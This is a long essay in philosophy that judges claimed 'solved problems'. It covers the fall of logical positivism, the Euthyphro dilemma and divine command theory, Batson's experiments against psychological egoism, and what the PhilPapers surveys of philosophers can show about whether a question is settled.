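This reply works well for words like "bachelor" but less well for scientific terms. In 1962 Hilary Putnam pointed out that before Einstein, physicists might have taken "kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed" as a definition. After Einstein they gave it up, and it is hard to say whether they changed the meaning of the term or corrected a mistake. Putnam accepted that there are analytic truths, but thought they were mostly trivial and that philosophers had relied on them too heavily.

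Philosophers dispute whether Quine refuted the analytic-synthetic distinction, and a later section gives the survey figures. They accept the more modest claim that scientists rarely test a hypothesis without relying on other hypotheses. Ayer had already granted this in 1936, which is why he allowed extra premises.

### What died

In 1967 Passmore wrote, "Logical positivism, then, is dead, or as dead as a philosophical movement ever becomes." The movement had lost its original home as well as the philosophical argument. A deranged student shot Schlick in 1936, and most of the others left Austria or Germany around the time the Nazis came to power there. They found a good audience in America, but according to Friedman's *Logical positivism* (1998), their influence began to wane around 1960, as Quine and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn became more prominent. When the broadcaster Bryan Magee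 asked Ayer on television in the late 1970s about the main defects of his early views, Ayer laughed and replied that "nearly all of it was false". He added that the details had been wrong or too simple but, according to The New World's *Everyday philosophy*, maintained that the spirit was right.

Such admissions are good evidence about the people who make them but less reliable evidence about the doctrines. Lutz (2024), in *On Hempel on Hempel*, argues that Hempel misdescribed his own earlier work when he publicly gave up the positivists' account of scientific theories in the 1960s, and that his new view was the same as the old one on most of the points at issue.

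Some philosophers have kept repairing the criterion. In 1986 Crispin Wright proposed, roughly, that the deduction must depend on every part of the premises. This blocks Church's argument, because in step 1 we could replace q and s with any other sentences and r would still follow. Wright published another repair in 1989, "Another Puncture—Another Patch". Sebastian Lutz has argued that several of Carnap's criteria for sentences are usable if we adopt Carnap's later way of separating a theory's conventions from its factual content. James Justus defends the method behind them, arguing that explication, unlike appeals to intuition, guides philosophers in choosing concepts. The repairs may yield a consistent criterion, but that alone would not show that sentences failing it are meaningless.

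Milder forms of verificationism, which are disputed, keep the connection between meaning and evidence without trying to abolish metaphysics. Cheryl Misak follows the pragmatist Peirce in requiring that a belief make some difference to experience, understood broadly enough to cover mathematics and ethics. Wright and Michael Dummett have explored the view that to understand a statement is to know what would justify it. One argument for such views is that we could not teach anyone a descriptive word if nobody could experience what it describes. A critic can reply that we understand "A dinosaur sneezed here" by understanding its parts, although no evidence of the sneeze remains. For statements about the past, Ayer also counted the evidence someone would have had at the time. This helps with the dinosaur, but it relies on our already understanding what it would have been like to be there.

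Historians have also revised their view of the positivists' aims. Michael Friedman argued in a 1999 book that they were less interested in basing science on sense experience than in a problem inherited from Kant, how science can be objective now that Einstein had overturned principles Kant thought a priori. On this reading, Carnap's 1928 book was mainly an attempt to describe the world by its structure alone, and Quine's criticism misses much of its purpose. This interpretation has been influential, but it does not solve the problems with Ayer's criteria.

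The movement's wider aims have had mixed success. Philosophers accept the use of formal logic to clarify arguments and theories, although the positivists share the credit with Frege and Russell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Empiricism* describes a concern for empirical method in the service of social reform, which the technical failures of the criterion do not affect. Passmore also thought it was widely agreed that metaphysics beyond experience was at least idle. But three years later Kripke gave his lectures on necessity, and metaphysics has since become respectable again. By 1973 Ayer himself no longer required a metaphysical theory to be verifiable, only to have some explanatory value.

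## Judging candidate results in ethics: the Euthyphro dilemma and psychological egoism

Philosophers often count two arguments among the results of ethics: the Euthyphro dilemma, which is about whether morality could come from God's commands, and the case against psychological egoism, the theory that all motives are ultimately selfish. Neither argument depends on which acts are wrong, so the positivists' view that "Stealing is wrong" gives no information does not affect them. Philosophers have argued against egoism since the eighteenth century, and Chappell's list of solved problems includes a version of each argument. We can assess the Euthyphro dilemma by reasoning alone, because it is about what explains what. Egoism is a claim about human motives, and psychologists have run experiments to test it.

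### Plato's argument about piety

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates, who is about to stand trial for impiety, asks a self-declared expert on religion what piety is. Euthyphro eventually answers that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro does not follow, so Socrates turns to carrying. A parcel is in the state of being carried because somebody carries it, and nobody carries it because it is in that state. The same goes for being loved. The argument then runs:

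1. The gods love the pious because it is pious. (Euthyphro agrees to this.)
2. A thing is god-loved because the gods love it. They do not love it because it is god-loved.
3. If being pious were the same as being god-loved, we could replace "pious" with "god-loved" in line 1. The gods would then love things because they are god-loved, which line 2 denies.
4. So being pious is not the same as being god-loved.

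Euthyphro accepts line 1 too easily. Socrates offers no argument for it, and someone who thinks that the gods' love makes things pious should reject it. Line 3 is also open to question. In line 1, "because" introduces the gods' reason, and swapping terms inside someone's reasons can make a true statement false, as it did with George IV's question about Scott. A thirsty man may reach for a glass because it contains water but not because it contains H₂O, even though water is H₂O. So the argument is good against a definition of what we have in mind when we call something pious, but weaker against a theory on which piety turns out to be the same property as being god-loved, as water turned out to be H₂O.

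### The modern dilemma

Modern philosophers replace the gods with a single God, all-powerful and perfectly good, and piety with moral obligation. Miller, in *Euthyphro Dilemma*, applies the question to divine command theory, on which an act is obligatory if and only if God commands it, and is obligatory because God commands it. Either

- God commands acts because they are right, or
- acts are right because God commands them.

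An act cannot be both obligatory because God commands it and commanded by God because it is already obligatory. If God commands honesty because it is already obligatory, the command does not make it obligatory.

Someone who holds that God commands acts because they are right has to give up divine command theory, since God's commands then follow a standard of right and wrong rather than create it. Some theists fear that such a standard would limit God's power. Others accept it without much worry and say that God knows the standard perfectly and teaches it to us.

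The view that acts are right because God commands them faces three objections. If goodness also comes from God's commands, "God is good" means only that God follows his own commands, which is little reason to worship him. If God had commanded somebody to torture a child to death, doing so would have been that person's duty. And before God commands anything, nothing is right or wrong, so he has no moral reason to command kindness rather than cruelty.

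According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002), nobody claims that every kind of value depends on God's will, and the theory becomes harder to defend against these objections the more it covers. A theory on which God's commands create every reason for acting has no good answer, because God would then have had no reason to choose one command over another. Some defenders accept the consequences, a response that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* lists as "Bite the Bullet". Their position is consistent, but they can no longer praise God for commanding wisely.

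### Adams, Alston and God's nature

William Alston, an American philosopher of religion, proposed taking one side of the dilemma for obligation and the other for goodness. On his view, acts are obligatory because God commands them, but they are good or bad whatever he commands, so he can command kindness because it is good. God's own goodness consists in being loving and just, not in doing his duty, since nobody gives him commands. Alston held that love is good because God himself is the standard of goodness, as a metal bar near Paris was once the standard for the metre. Other things were a metre long if they matched the bar, and no further standard was needed to show that the bar was a metre long.

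Comparing God to a bar used as the standard of length explains how a particular thing can serve as a standard. But people chose the bar by convention and could have chosen a longer one. A critic can ask whether love is good because God is loving, so that cruelty would have been good if God had been cruel, or whether God is a fit standard because he is loving. The first answer is hard to believe, and the second makes love valuable for a reason that does not involve God.

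Robert Adams defended two versions of divine command theory. In the first, from 1973, he proposed that when Jews and Christians talk about morality, "wrong" means "contrary to God's commands". On that view, a Christian who says that gambling is wrong and an atheist who says that it isn't are not disagreeing, because they mean different things by the word. Many thoughtful Jews and Christians also use "wrong" correctly while denying that it means this.

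In 1979 Adams therefore gave up the claim about meaning and drew on Kripke's and Putnam's work on necessary truths that people learn by observation. Anyone who understands the word "wrong" knows that wrongness is a property of acts and a reason to oppose them, that people generally oppose what they think wrong, and that some acts, such as torture for fun, are wrong. This describes a role without saying which property fills it, just as people knew what water does before chemists knew what it is. Adams argued that being contrary to the commands of a loving God is the property that best fills the role. On this view, an atheist can still know that torture is wrong, and the commands of a cruel God would create no obligations.

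One weakness of the comparison with water is that chemists can show an unbeliever that water is H₂O, whereas Adams's identification looks best only to someone who already believes in a loving God who makes his commands known. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises another difficulty. Adams also thinks that the idea of an obligation includes somebody having made a demand. If so, it is hard to see who but God could make the demands of morality, and a person could work this out just by thinking about the word. The identity would then be a priori, unlike "water is H₂O", and would again be a claim about meaning.

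A third reply appeals to God's nature. A perfectly loving and just God could not command anyone to torture a child, so the case in which torture would be a duty is impossible. The defender can accept the sentence "If God commanded torture, torture would be obligatory", because on the usual logic of such conditionals any sentence with an impossible "if" part is trivially true. Critics answer that some of these sentences are false. "If seven were even, it would be divisible by two" seems true, but "If seven were even, fish would sing" does not, and they think the sentence about torture is also false. This argument has produced a large literature since 2005, and logicians disagree about how to treat such conditionals.

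The appeal to God's nature raises a harder problem. If God forbids torture because it is cruel, why not say that it is wrong because it is cruel, and leave out the command? Miller suggests that reasons often conflict, and God's command may settle what they leave open, much as a speed limit makes 30 binding on a road where there were reasons for both 25 and 35. This is plausible for which day to keep as the Sabbath, but it does not help with torture, because all the reasons count against it.

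For such cases, Adams's followers need his claim that an obligation, unlike a mere reason, requires a demand within a relationship. Erik Wielenberg replies that other people can make demands on us and hold us to account, so obligations do not require God. Mark Murphy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia article, asks why a reason that binds us just as a legitimate command does should not count as an obligation merely because nobody gave the command.

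The claim that God's commands cannot both create every moral standard and be given for good reasons is accepted. The argument for it relies mostly on logic, with the modest premise that nothing can explain itself. Adams and Alston restricted divine command theory to the claim that only obligations come from God's commands, but some philosophers still reject that restriction. In 2021, Laura Callahan partially defended the unrestricted theory, arguing that human nature limits what God could ask of us. The restricted theory is disputed, but the dilemma does not refute it.

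### Whether there could be right and wrong without God

Chappell's claim that right and wrong do not depend on God's existence goes further than the dilemma does. The reader of *Examples of Solved Philosophy* who objected to this claim still thought it easy to demolish the crudest view, that God sets the rules arbitrarily, and the dilemma does about that much. Chappell's claim also requires the premise that God could matter to morality only by issuing commands, which many theists reject. Adams, for example, thinks that being good consists in resembling God, which involves no command.

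Even so, there are good arguments for Chappell's claim. A person with a toothache has a reason to see a dentist, and it is hard to see how that reason could depend on theology. Adams's comparison with water also supports the claim. Just as "water" would have stood for XYZ if XYZ had filled the lakes, some other property may fill the role of wrongness if there is no God.

But some informed people reject the claim. A person can define "sin" as an offence against God, believe that there is no God, and conclude that there are no sins. In 1958 Elizabeth Anscombe argued that the notion of moral obligation is similar, since it makes sense only with a divine lawgiver. The atheist J. L. Mackie and the theist George Mavrodes agreed that we could make sense of morality's authority over us if there were a God, and not otherwise. If they are right, morality does depend on whether there is a God. Chappell's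 comparison with people who dispute evolution does not fit Anscombe or Mackie, and his claim is at best a majority view.

### What egoists claim

A man sets his alarm because he wants to catch an early train, and he wants to catch it because he wants to visit his sister in hospital. This chain has to end in an ultimate desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake. Psychological egoism is the thesis that every ultimate desire is for one's own good. Hedonists, the best-known egoists, hold that we ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain. On their view, the man may care about his sister's recovery, but only because her illness makes him miserable or her gratitude would please him.

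Psychological egoism is different from biological claims about altruism, though popular books often confuse them. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it leaves an organism with fewer descendants and another organism with more. An insect with no desires can be altruistic in that sense. A mother who helps her baby thrive is not altruistic in that sense, because she is increasing her own chance of having descendants. But if she wants the baby to thrive for its own sake, she is a counterexample to egoism.

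Egoists can explain away almost any example of apparent altruism. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, consider a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He may have wanted to escape the shame of letting them die, or expected a reward in heaven, or misjudged the danger. Critics therefore complain that nothing could falsify egoism. The complaint is fair against anyone who invents such a story for every case and counts it as evidence. It is also fair against anyone who argues that all desires are selfish because they belong to the person who has them. That argument makes egoism true but empty, since whether a desire is selfish depends on what it is for. But egoism itself has a substantive implication, that nobody has an ultimate desire for someone else's welfare, and we can look for evidence that somebody does.

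### Butler on pleasure

A popular argument for egoism is that people who help others get satisfaction from it, so satisfaction must be what they are after. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered it in sermons published in 1726 by distinguishing the object of a desire from the pleasure of satisfying it. A hungry man wants food, and he enjoys his dinner because he wanted it. If he had wanted nothing except pleasure, dinner would have satisfied no desire and given him no pleasure of this kind. Similarly, a woman who is delighted by a friend's recovery must already have wanted the friend to get well. Butler also pointed out that a vengeful man wants somebody else to suffer, which is a desire for neither his own good nor the other person's.

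C. D. Broad wrote in 1930 that Butler had killed psychological egoism. But the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that Butler's argument about pleasure fails. Hedonists agree that a hungry man wants food, but say he wants it because he expects to enjoy it or to stop feeling hungry. Butler shows how the desire for food leads to pleasure, but not where that desire came from. Some pleasures, such as the unexpected smell of violets, also do not depend on any earlier desire.

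Butler refuted the inference from "we get pleasure from achieving our goals" to "pleasure is our goal". A runner always gets hot, but she does not run in order to get hot. Philosophers accept this logical point, and Batson and Shaw also begin from it. Whether Butler's argument from pleasure refutes egoism is disputed, but Sober and Wilson are right that it does not. The case of revenge counts against egoism only if the vengeful man is not after the pleasure of getting even.

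### Elaine and the electric shocks

To find out which of two goals a person really has, Batson and Shaw's method is to arrange things so that the person can reach one without the other, and watch what the person does. They explain it with a story like this one. A woman is unusually friendly to a rich colleague in a week when she would love to go to a concert, and he cannot tell whether she likes him or hopes that he will buy her a ticket. If her father then sends her two tickets and she invites somebody else, the colleague knows that she was hoping for a ticket.

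C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, applied this to his empathy-altruism hypothesis. It holds that empathy, by which he means feelings such as sympathy and compassion for someone in need, produces an ultimate desire for that person's welfare. The obvious egoistic rival is that watching someone suffer is unpleasant and we help in order to feel better, though a person who wants only to feel better can also walk away.

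The best-known test appeared in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch another student, Elaine, on what they took to be live television. They were actually watching a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. She appeared to receive electric shocks while doing a task, and explained that a childhood trauma made even mild shocks very hard for her. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

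The team told some students that if they refused to take the shocks they would have to watch eight more rounds, and told others that they could leave at once. It also had each student read a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that made her interests and values seem either very like the student's own or very unlike them, since people tend to feel more for those who resemble them. The table shows how many students offered to take the shocks.

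| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most students left if they could when Elaine was unlike them, but when she was like them, nearly all offered to help whether or not they could leave. This is hard to explain if they merely wanted to stop watching. Each group had only 11 students, so 18% means two people, but Batson and Shaw report more than half a dozen experiments of this design with consistent results. In one of them, students were told that the shocks would be "clearly painful", and even those who felt for the victim tended to leave if they could. Batson explains this by saying that a desire to help can lose to a stronger desire to avoid pain. This is reasonable, but it suggests that the desire to help was not very strong.

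In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed in a preregistered online study of 680 people that those who feel empathy help more. The result eases concern about the small samples in earlier studies, but egoists never disputed it; they deny that the help is altruistic.

### Rival explanations

An egoist can reply that leaving the room does not end the discomfort. Someone who feels for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her, and may help because that is the only way to stop. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to escape such thoughts. Those who felt empathy helped more even when they expected to escape the thoughts easily.

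A 1986 experiment tested whether people help because they fear what others will think. Students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet and could then offer to spend time with her. For some of them, sealed envelopes and anonymous forms ensured that nobody would know if they refused. Even then, students whom the experimenters had asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time than the others did.

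The fear of a guilty conscience is harder to rule out as a motive for helping. Batson's team reasoned that people would feel less guilty if they had an excuse not to help. In one 1988 study, students learned that most of the people asked before them had said no. This made students with little empathy less likely to help, but not those with more. In another study, students could take someone's shocks only if they first passed a test. If the test was so hard that most people failed, a student could offer to help, fail on purpose and feel no guilt. Students with little empathy did worse on a hard test than on an easy one, while students with more empathy did better.

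The social psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. They gave some participants a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while. These people helped less, apparently because they thought helping could no longer cheer them up. Batson's team replied in 1989 with an experiment in which some participants expected to watch a cheering film whether or not they helped. Among participants who felt empathy, those expecting the film helped just as much as those who weren't.

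In 1997 Cialdini's group suggested instead that we help people whom we see as part of ourselves. Participants chose the pair of overlapping circles that best showed how close they felt to the other person, and rated how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them. These answers predicted helping, and empathy seemed to add nothing to the prediction. Batson and colleagues found faults in the method, and after they corrected these faults, empathy again predicted helping.

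The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, revised 2025) has a better answer to the proposal about oneness. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the same person at 70. Helping a friend would be egoistic in that way only if the helper had the delusion that she and her friend were literally one person, and overlapping circles show only that people feel close.

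The article adds an egoistic explanation that nobody has ruled out. Participants may have believed that God could see what the sealed envelopes hid from other people, and helped because they feared divine punishment, especially if they thought God cares most about the people for whom they feel sympathy. Researchers could test this by comparing believers with atheists.

### An argument from evolution

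Sober and Wilson thought that experiments of this kind could not settle the matter, because a hedonist can always suggest another hidden benefit. They asked instead how natural selection would have made parents look after their children. A father who ultimately wants only to avoid pain will feed his hungry daughter if her hunger distresses him and he believes that feeding her will end his distress. If he feels no distress that day, or thinks a drink would end it faster, she goes hungry. A father who also wants her to be well for her own sake has a second motive that does not depend on his feelings, so he will feed her more reliably. Sober and Wilson argued that this arrangement would have been no harder to evolve, since even the hedonist must want his daughter to be well as a means to his own comfort.

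Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that the hedonistic father's belief might be one that no bad mood or clever argument could dislodge. Evolution might have given parents a fixed, automatic expectation that neglecting a child will be painful for them, and they would then care for their children just as reliably without any altruistic desires. Armin Schulz replied in 2011 that Sober and Wilson's argument survives Stich's objections. Even so, an argument about which design would have worked better can show only what probably evolved.

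In a 2010 chapter, Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder judged that Batson had made real progress without proving that altruism exists. The 2025 article keeps that verdict and explains how much remains to be done. Batson's experiments did not rule out that people help because they want to obey a moral principle or a social norm for its own sake, or out of habit, with no ultimate desire involved. These explanations would also make egoism false, because a person who helps only because it is the custom is not pursuing her own good. A single exception is enough to refute egoism, so it could fail even if Batson's hypothesis is wrong.

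Studies of small children offer further evidence against egoism. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, without any reward and even when they have to stop playing. Rewarding 20-month-olds for helping made them less willing to help afterwards, which is surprising if they were helping to get rewards. Children of that age are probably too young to worry about their reputation. But their parents may have praised them for helping before, and no study of children has tested as many egoistic explanations as Batson's experiments did.

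Most philosophers think psychological egoism is false, and Chappell was right that few still defend it. But the reasons they usually give for rejecting it come from Butler, and those defeat only a bad argument for the theory. The evidence against the theory comes from experiments, and the people who know that evidence best still list explanations they have not tested. Batson's more specific claim, that empathy produces an ultimate desire for another person's welfare, is disputed.

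## Using surveys of philosophers as evidence that a question is settled

Many verdicts on the famous cases depend on claims about what philosophers think, such as the claim that hardly anyone still defends psychological egoism. The best evidence about such claims comes from two surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. The surveys cover only some of the cases, and the percentages need careful reading.

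### Who answered, and how to read the figures

In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) describe the first survey, from November 2009. They sent 30 multiple-choice questions to the 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, nearly all in English-speaking countries and all strong in analytic philosophy. The survey was completed by 931 of the faculty members (47%).

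*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the second survey, which took place in October and November 2020. It had 100 questions and went to 7,685 people, who were either regular staff of philosophy departments in six mainly English-speaking countries or philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone answered 40 main questions. Each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of the respondents, but respondents could volunteer to answer more, and 925 answered all 100.

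On each question, a person could accept an answer or lean towards it, and the published percentages add the two together. Someone who is certain that there is a priori knowledge therefore counts the same as someone who thinks it slightly more likely than not. In 2020 people could also endorse several answers, and Bourget and Chalmers count them under each one, so the percentages for a question can add up to more than 100. For example, 54% accepted or leaned towards classical logic, but only 49% chose it alone. The 2020 percentages also leave out anyone who skipped a question or did not know the issue well enough, whereas the 2009 percentages include such people under "other". The main figures from the two years are therefore not directly comparable.

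### Answers on the famous cases

The table gives the 2020 results for questions that bear on the cases. The last two columns compare specialists in the relevant field with everyone else. They leave out "other" answers, such as "undecided", so their figures are not comparable with those in the second column.

| Question | All respondents | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of knowledge | Justified true belief 24%, another analysis 32%, no analysis 31% | Justified true belief: 20% of epistemologists | 30% |
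| Is there a priori knowledge? | Yes 73%, no 18% | Yes: 83% of epistemologists | 79% |
| Is there an analytic-synthetic distinction? | Yes 62%, no 26% | No significant difference | |
| Truth | Correspondence 51%, deflationary 25%, epistemic 10% | Deflationary: 37% of philosophers of language | 28% |
| Proper names | Millian 39%, Fregean 36% | Fregean: 40% of philosophers of language | 52% |
| Theory of reference | Causal 46%, descriptive 22%, deflationary 15% | No significant difference | |
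| Logic | Classical 54%, non-classical 26% | Classical: 54% of logicians | 73% |
| True contradictions | Impossible 71%, some exist 12%, possible but none exist 5% | No significant difference | |
| Foundations of mathematics | Structuralism 21%, set theory 15%, intuitionism and similar views 15%, logicism 12%, formalism 6% | Structuralism: 53% of philosophers of mathematics | 31% |
| Moral judgement | Cognitivism 69%, non-cognitivism 21% | Cognitivism: 83% of specialists in metaethics | 77% |
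| God | Atheism 67%, theism 19% | Theism: 78% of philosophers of religion | 17% |

Epistemic theories define truth in terms of what we could be justified in believing. Millians hold that a name contributes to a sentence's meaning only the thing it stands for, while Fregeans hold that a name also has a sense. Structuralists think mathematics describes structures, such as the order of the whole numbers, rather than particular objects. Non-cognitivists agree with Carnap and Ayer that "Stealing is wrong" does not state a fact.

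Most philosophers surveyed accept the analytic-synthetic distinction, so it is hard to maintain that Quine is known to have refuted it. The figures for logic are a reason not to rely on the profession as a whole, since the philosophers who know most about the alternatives to classical logic are less inclined than their colleagues to accept classical logic. The even split over names is little evidence for or against Kripke's argument, because a Fregean can agree that names are rigid.

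Bourget and Chalmers did not ask in their surveys of philosophers about Frege's quantifiers, Gödel's theorems, Hilbert's programme, Tarski's theorem, Arrow's theorem, Russell's analysis of "the", the necessary a posteriori, the verification principle, the Euthyphro dilemma or psychological egoism. They also did not ask whether Smith has knowledge in Gettier's case.

This last omission matters because about a quarter of respondents chose "justified true belief". PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists the options as "other analysis, justified true belief, or no analysis", without mentioning Gettier or defining justification. Someone who thinks that a belief like Smith's is not really justified can choose "justified true belief" and still agree with Gettier that Smith doesn't know. Others may have meant that the definition is good enough for most purposes. These readings probably explain many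 of the answers, since very few philosophers have argued in print that Smith knows, but nobody has checked. If most of the epistemologists who chose this answer think that Smith knows, Gettier's refutation is only a majority view. Its grade of "accepted" is therefore provisional until someone asks them directly.

### Agreement and changes of mind

The widest agreement was that some adult humans are conscious, which 95% accepted and 0.2% rejected. On the same question, 89% accepted that some cats are conscious, and 89% denied that any particles are. Next, 82% held that abortion in the first three months of pregnancy is permissible, 80% held that there is an external world and that scepticism about it is mistaken, 77% would refuse to enter a machine that supplied pleasant but unreal experiences, and 75% held that capital punishment is wrong. None of these views is on Chappell's list of solved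 problems. Many people with no training in philosophy would give some of the same answers, so the agreement need not come from philosophical argument.

Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took part both times. Among these people, support for classical logic fell from 52.5% to 44.5%, and support for non-classical logic rose from 13.6% to 15.1%. Bourget and Chalmers define an answer's strength as its percentage minus the average percentage for all the answers offered, and its "swing" as the change in strength. The average of the two answers fell from about 33% to 30%, so non-classical logic went from 19.5 points below average to 14.7 below, a swing of 4.8 points. Most of the support classical logic lost, however, went to "other" answers, which here include endorsing both kinds of logic.

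The largest swing, 5.9 points, was on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Support for diverting it fell from 75% to 67%, and support for leaving it alone rose from 6% to 11%. The next largest, 5.4 points, was away from invariantism, the view that the standard for knowing something is the same in every conversation. The third largest was towards non-classical logic, followed by swings towards virtue ethics (4.4 points), which puts good character at the centre of morality, and non-cognitivism (4.2 points).

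Other answers relevant to the cases hardly changed. Among the same people, support for the analytic-synthetic distinction fell from 65% to 64%, and support for theism rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. Most net changes were under two points, which Bourget and Chalmers take to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. They are probably right, but a small net change could also result from many changes in opposite directions.

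### Predicting the results

Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a second study that asked people to predict its results. For each question, participants estimated what percentage of philosophers in the 99 surveyed departments would favour each answer and what percentage would choose something else. PhilPapers reports 727 participants, of whom 438 were professional philosophers or had doctorates. Individual predictions were typically quite inaccurate, and the group's average predictions also substantially overestimated or underestimated the popularity of several important positions.

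Mistakes about what other philosophers believe can affect how philosophers argue. Bourget and Chalmers imagine an author who accepts the analytic-synthetic distinction and thinks it would strengthen her article, but leaves it out because she believes most philosophers reject it. If most accept it, she has needlessly made her article worse. They suggest that what passes for received wisdom depends less on what most people believe than on what most people think most people believe.

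Anyone who writes that nearly all philosophers accept some result is also predicting what philosophers believe, usually without data. The study is a good reason to distrust such remarks. It isn't conclusive, because it may be easier to know that almost everyone agrees than to guess how people divide over a live dispute.

### What the percentages leave out

For the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers looked for questions that covered many areas, worked as multiple choice and would be familiar to at least half the people they asked. In 2009 they concentrated on topics that analytic philosophers discuss widely. These are sensible aims, but they tend to leave out settled questions, because philosophers do not keep discussing at length what they no longer dispute. Nobody would learn much by asking philosophers whether "some book was read by every student" implies "every student read some book".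 The low level of agreement in the surveys is therefore not evidence that philosophers agree on little.

An essay in The Point argues that the survey format suits philosophers who defend one of two or three set answers and leaves out those who challenge the question, as Wittgenstein did. The 2009 results give this some support. Specialists rejected the choice they were offered slightly more often than others did (15% against 12% of the time), and 23% of them rejected the choice between Fregean and Millian views of names.

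The respondents also have similar backgrounds. In 2020, 1,430 of the 1,785 called themselves analytic philosophers, and 1,004 worked in the United States. Their answers still vary with where they studied. Those with British doctorates were more likely to think, with Williamson, that knowledge has no analysis (a correlation of 0.20), and those with Canadian doctorates were more likely to choose justified true belief (0.16). These correlations are weak but not negligible, since a correlation of 0.20 in the 2009 survey corresponded to a difference of 70% against 52%. If arguments alone determined what people think about knowledge, the country of their doctorate should not matter.

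Some of the changes in the survey results since 2009 seem to come more from new respondents than from philosophers changing their minds. In comparable departments, belief in a priori knowledge rose from 71% to 75%, but among people who answered both times it fell from 74% to 72%, so newcomers must account for the rise. They may have better arguments, or their teachers may have had different tastes, and we can't tell which from the figures. The same uncertainty applies to Chalmers's suggestion that Quine's influence made the analytic-synthetic distinction unpopular for a time.

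The 2020 results also depend on who chose to reply. Specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and neighbouring fields were over-represented by about half, and women were under-represented. Bourget and Chalmers corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and for the 60 additional questions they also excluded the volunteers. This rarely changed a figure by more than three points. But reweighting lowered the share who think true contradictions are impossible from 54% to 45%. That group includes nearly everyone who rejects Priest's solution to the liar paradox. Both percentages are lower than the one in the table because they count people who skipped the question. On the analysis of knowledge, the corrections moved justified true belief (25%) ahead of "no analysis" (23%).

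Sometimes the order of the questions matters too. Leaving out "other" answers, 89% of respondents would divert the trolley if they answered before a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people, but only 78% if they answered after it. Such a strong effect seems to be unusual. Bourget and Chalmers checked 9,900 ordered pairs of questions and found only one other comparable effect, on cognitivism about moral judgement, which they think may be a fluke.

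### Specialists on religion

Surveying only specialists, in the hope of avoiding some of these problems, can give very different results. Among philosophers of religion, 78% are theists and 74% think that a designer explains why the laws of physics seem fine-tuned for life, compared with 17% and 13% of other philosophers. If specialists are the best judges, these figures are strong evidence for theism.

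The obvious alternative is that religious people are more likely to take up the philosophy of religion. Based on the percentages of theists and atheists in the whole sample and among the specialists, a theist is about twelve times as likely as an atheist to list the field as a specialism. We cannot tell from this ratio whether the belief or the specialism came first, and Bourget and Chalmers point out that the influence could run either way or both ways. But theism hardly gained or lost support among people who answered both surveys, which suggests that conversions are rare once a career is under way. Most of the theists in the field probably held their view before they entered it.

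Selection of this kind is less of a worry for other specialisms. Few people probably became epistemologists because they were already committed to rejecting justified true belief, so epistemologists more likely choose that view less often because they know the counterexamples better. To test this, researchers would have to survey students before they specialise and again some years later.

### When agreement counts as evidence

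Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that a view's popularity is evidence of its truth. They note that we treat agreement among scientists as strong evidence, for instance about evolution or climate change, but add that philosophers' views arguably converge less over time.

Agreement among philosophers can still be evidence for a claim, depending on why they agree. If a hundred philosophers accept a claim because their teachers did, their agreement is little better evidence than the teachers' opinion. If each of them can state the reasons and answer the standard objections, then each has had a chance to find a mistake, and an outsider can examine the reasons too. Their agreement then counts as evidence even if they had similar training, though similar training makes them more likely to miss the same mistakes.

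Bryan Frances argues that multiple-choice questions about rival theories miss much of the agreement among philosophers. For example, theists and atheists mostly agree that terrible suffering is some reason to doubt that a perfectly good and all-powerful God exists. He also counts agreement on heavily conditional claims, such as the claim that if identity is necessary and two names are rigid, then a true identity sentence containing them is necessary.

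Frances is right that surveys understate this agreement, and many of the firmest results in the famous cases are conditional in this way. But nobody has measured how much of this agreement there is, and some of it is trivial. People who agree about the reasons on each side can still weigh them differently, so this kind of agreement does not settle whether God exists.

### Whether a percentage can stand for "settled"

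Surveys of scientists show what strong agreement looks like. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey that asked Earth scientists whether human activity is a significant factor in changing the average global temperature. Of 3,146 respondents, 82% said yes, as did 75 of the 77 who specialised in climate science and published mainly on climate change. The response rate was about 31%, not much higher than that of Bourget and Chalmers's second survey. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 98% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that humans have evolved over time.

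None of the philosophical questions in the table comes close to the level of agreement among climate scientists. The highest agreement among specialists is 83%, for a priori knowledge and for cognitivism about moral judgement, and that excludes everyone who answered "other". But a higher percentage would not be enough on its own to show that a question is settled. A critic could say that people who doubt climate change do not become climate scientists, just as atheists seldom become philosophers of religion. Climate scientists can answer this critic by pointing to measurements and physical theory that people outside the field can check.

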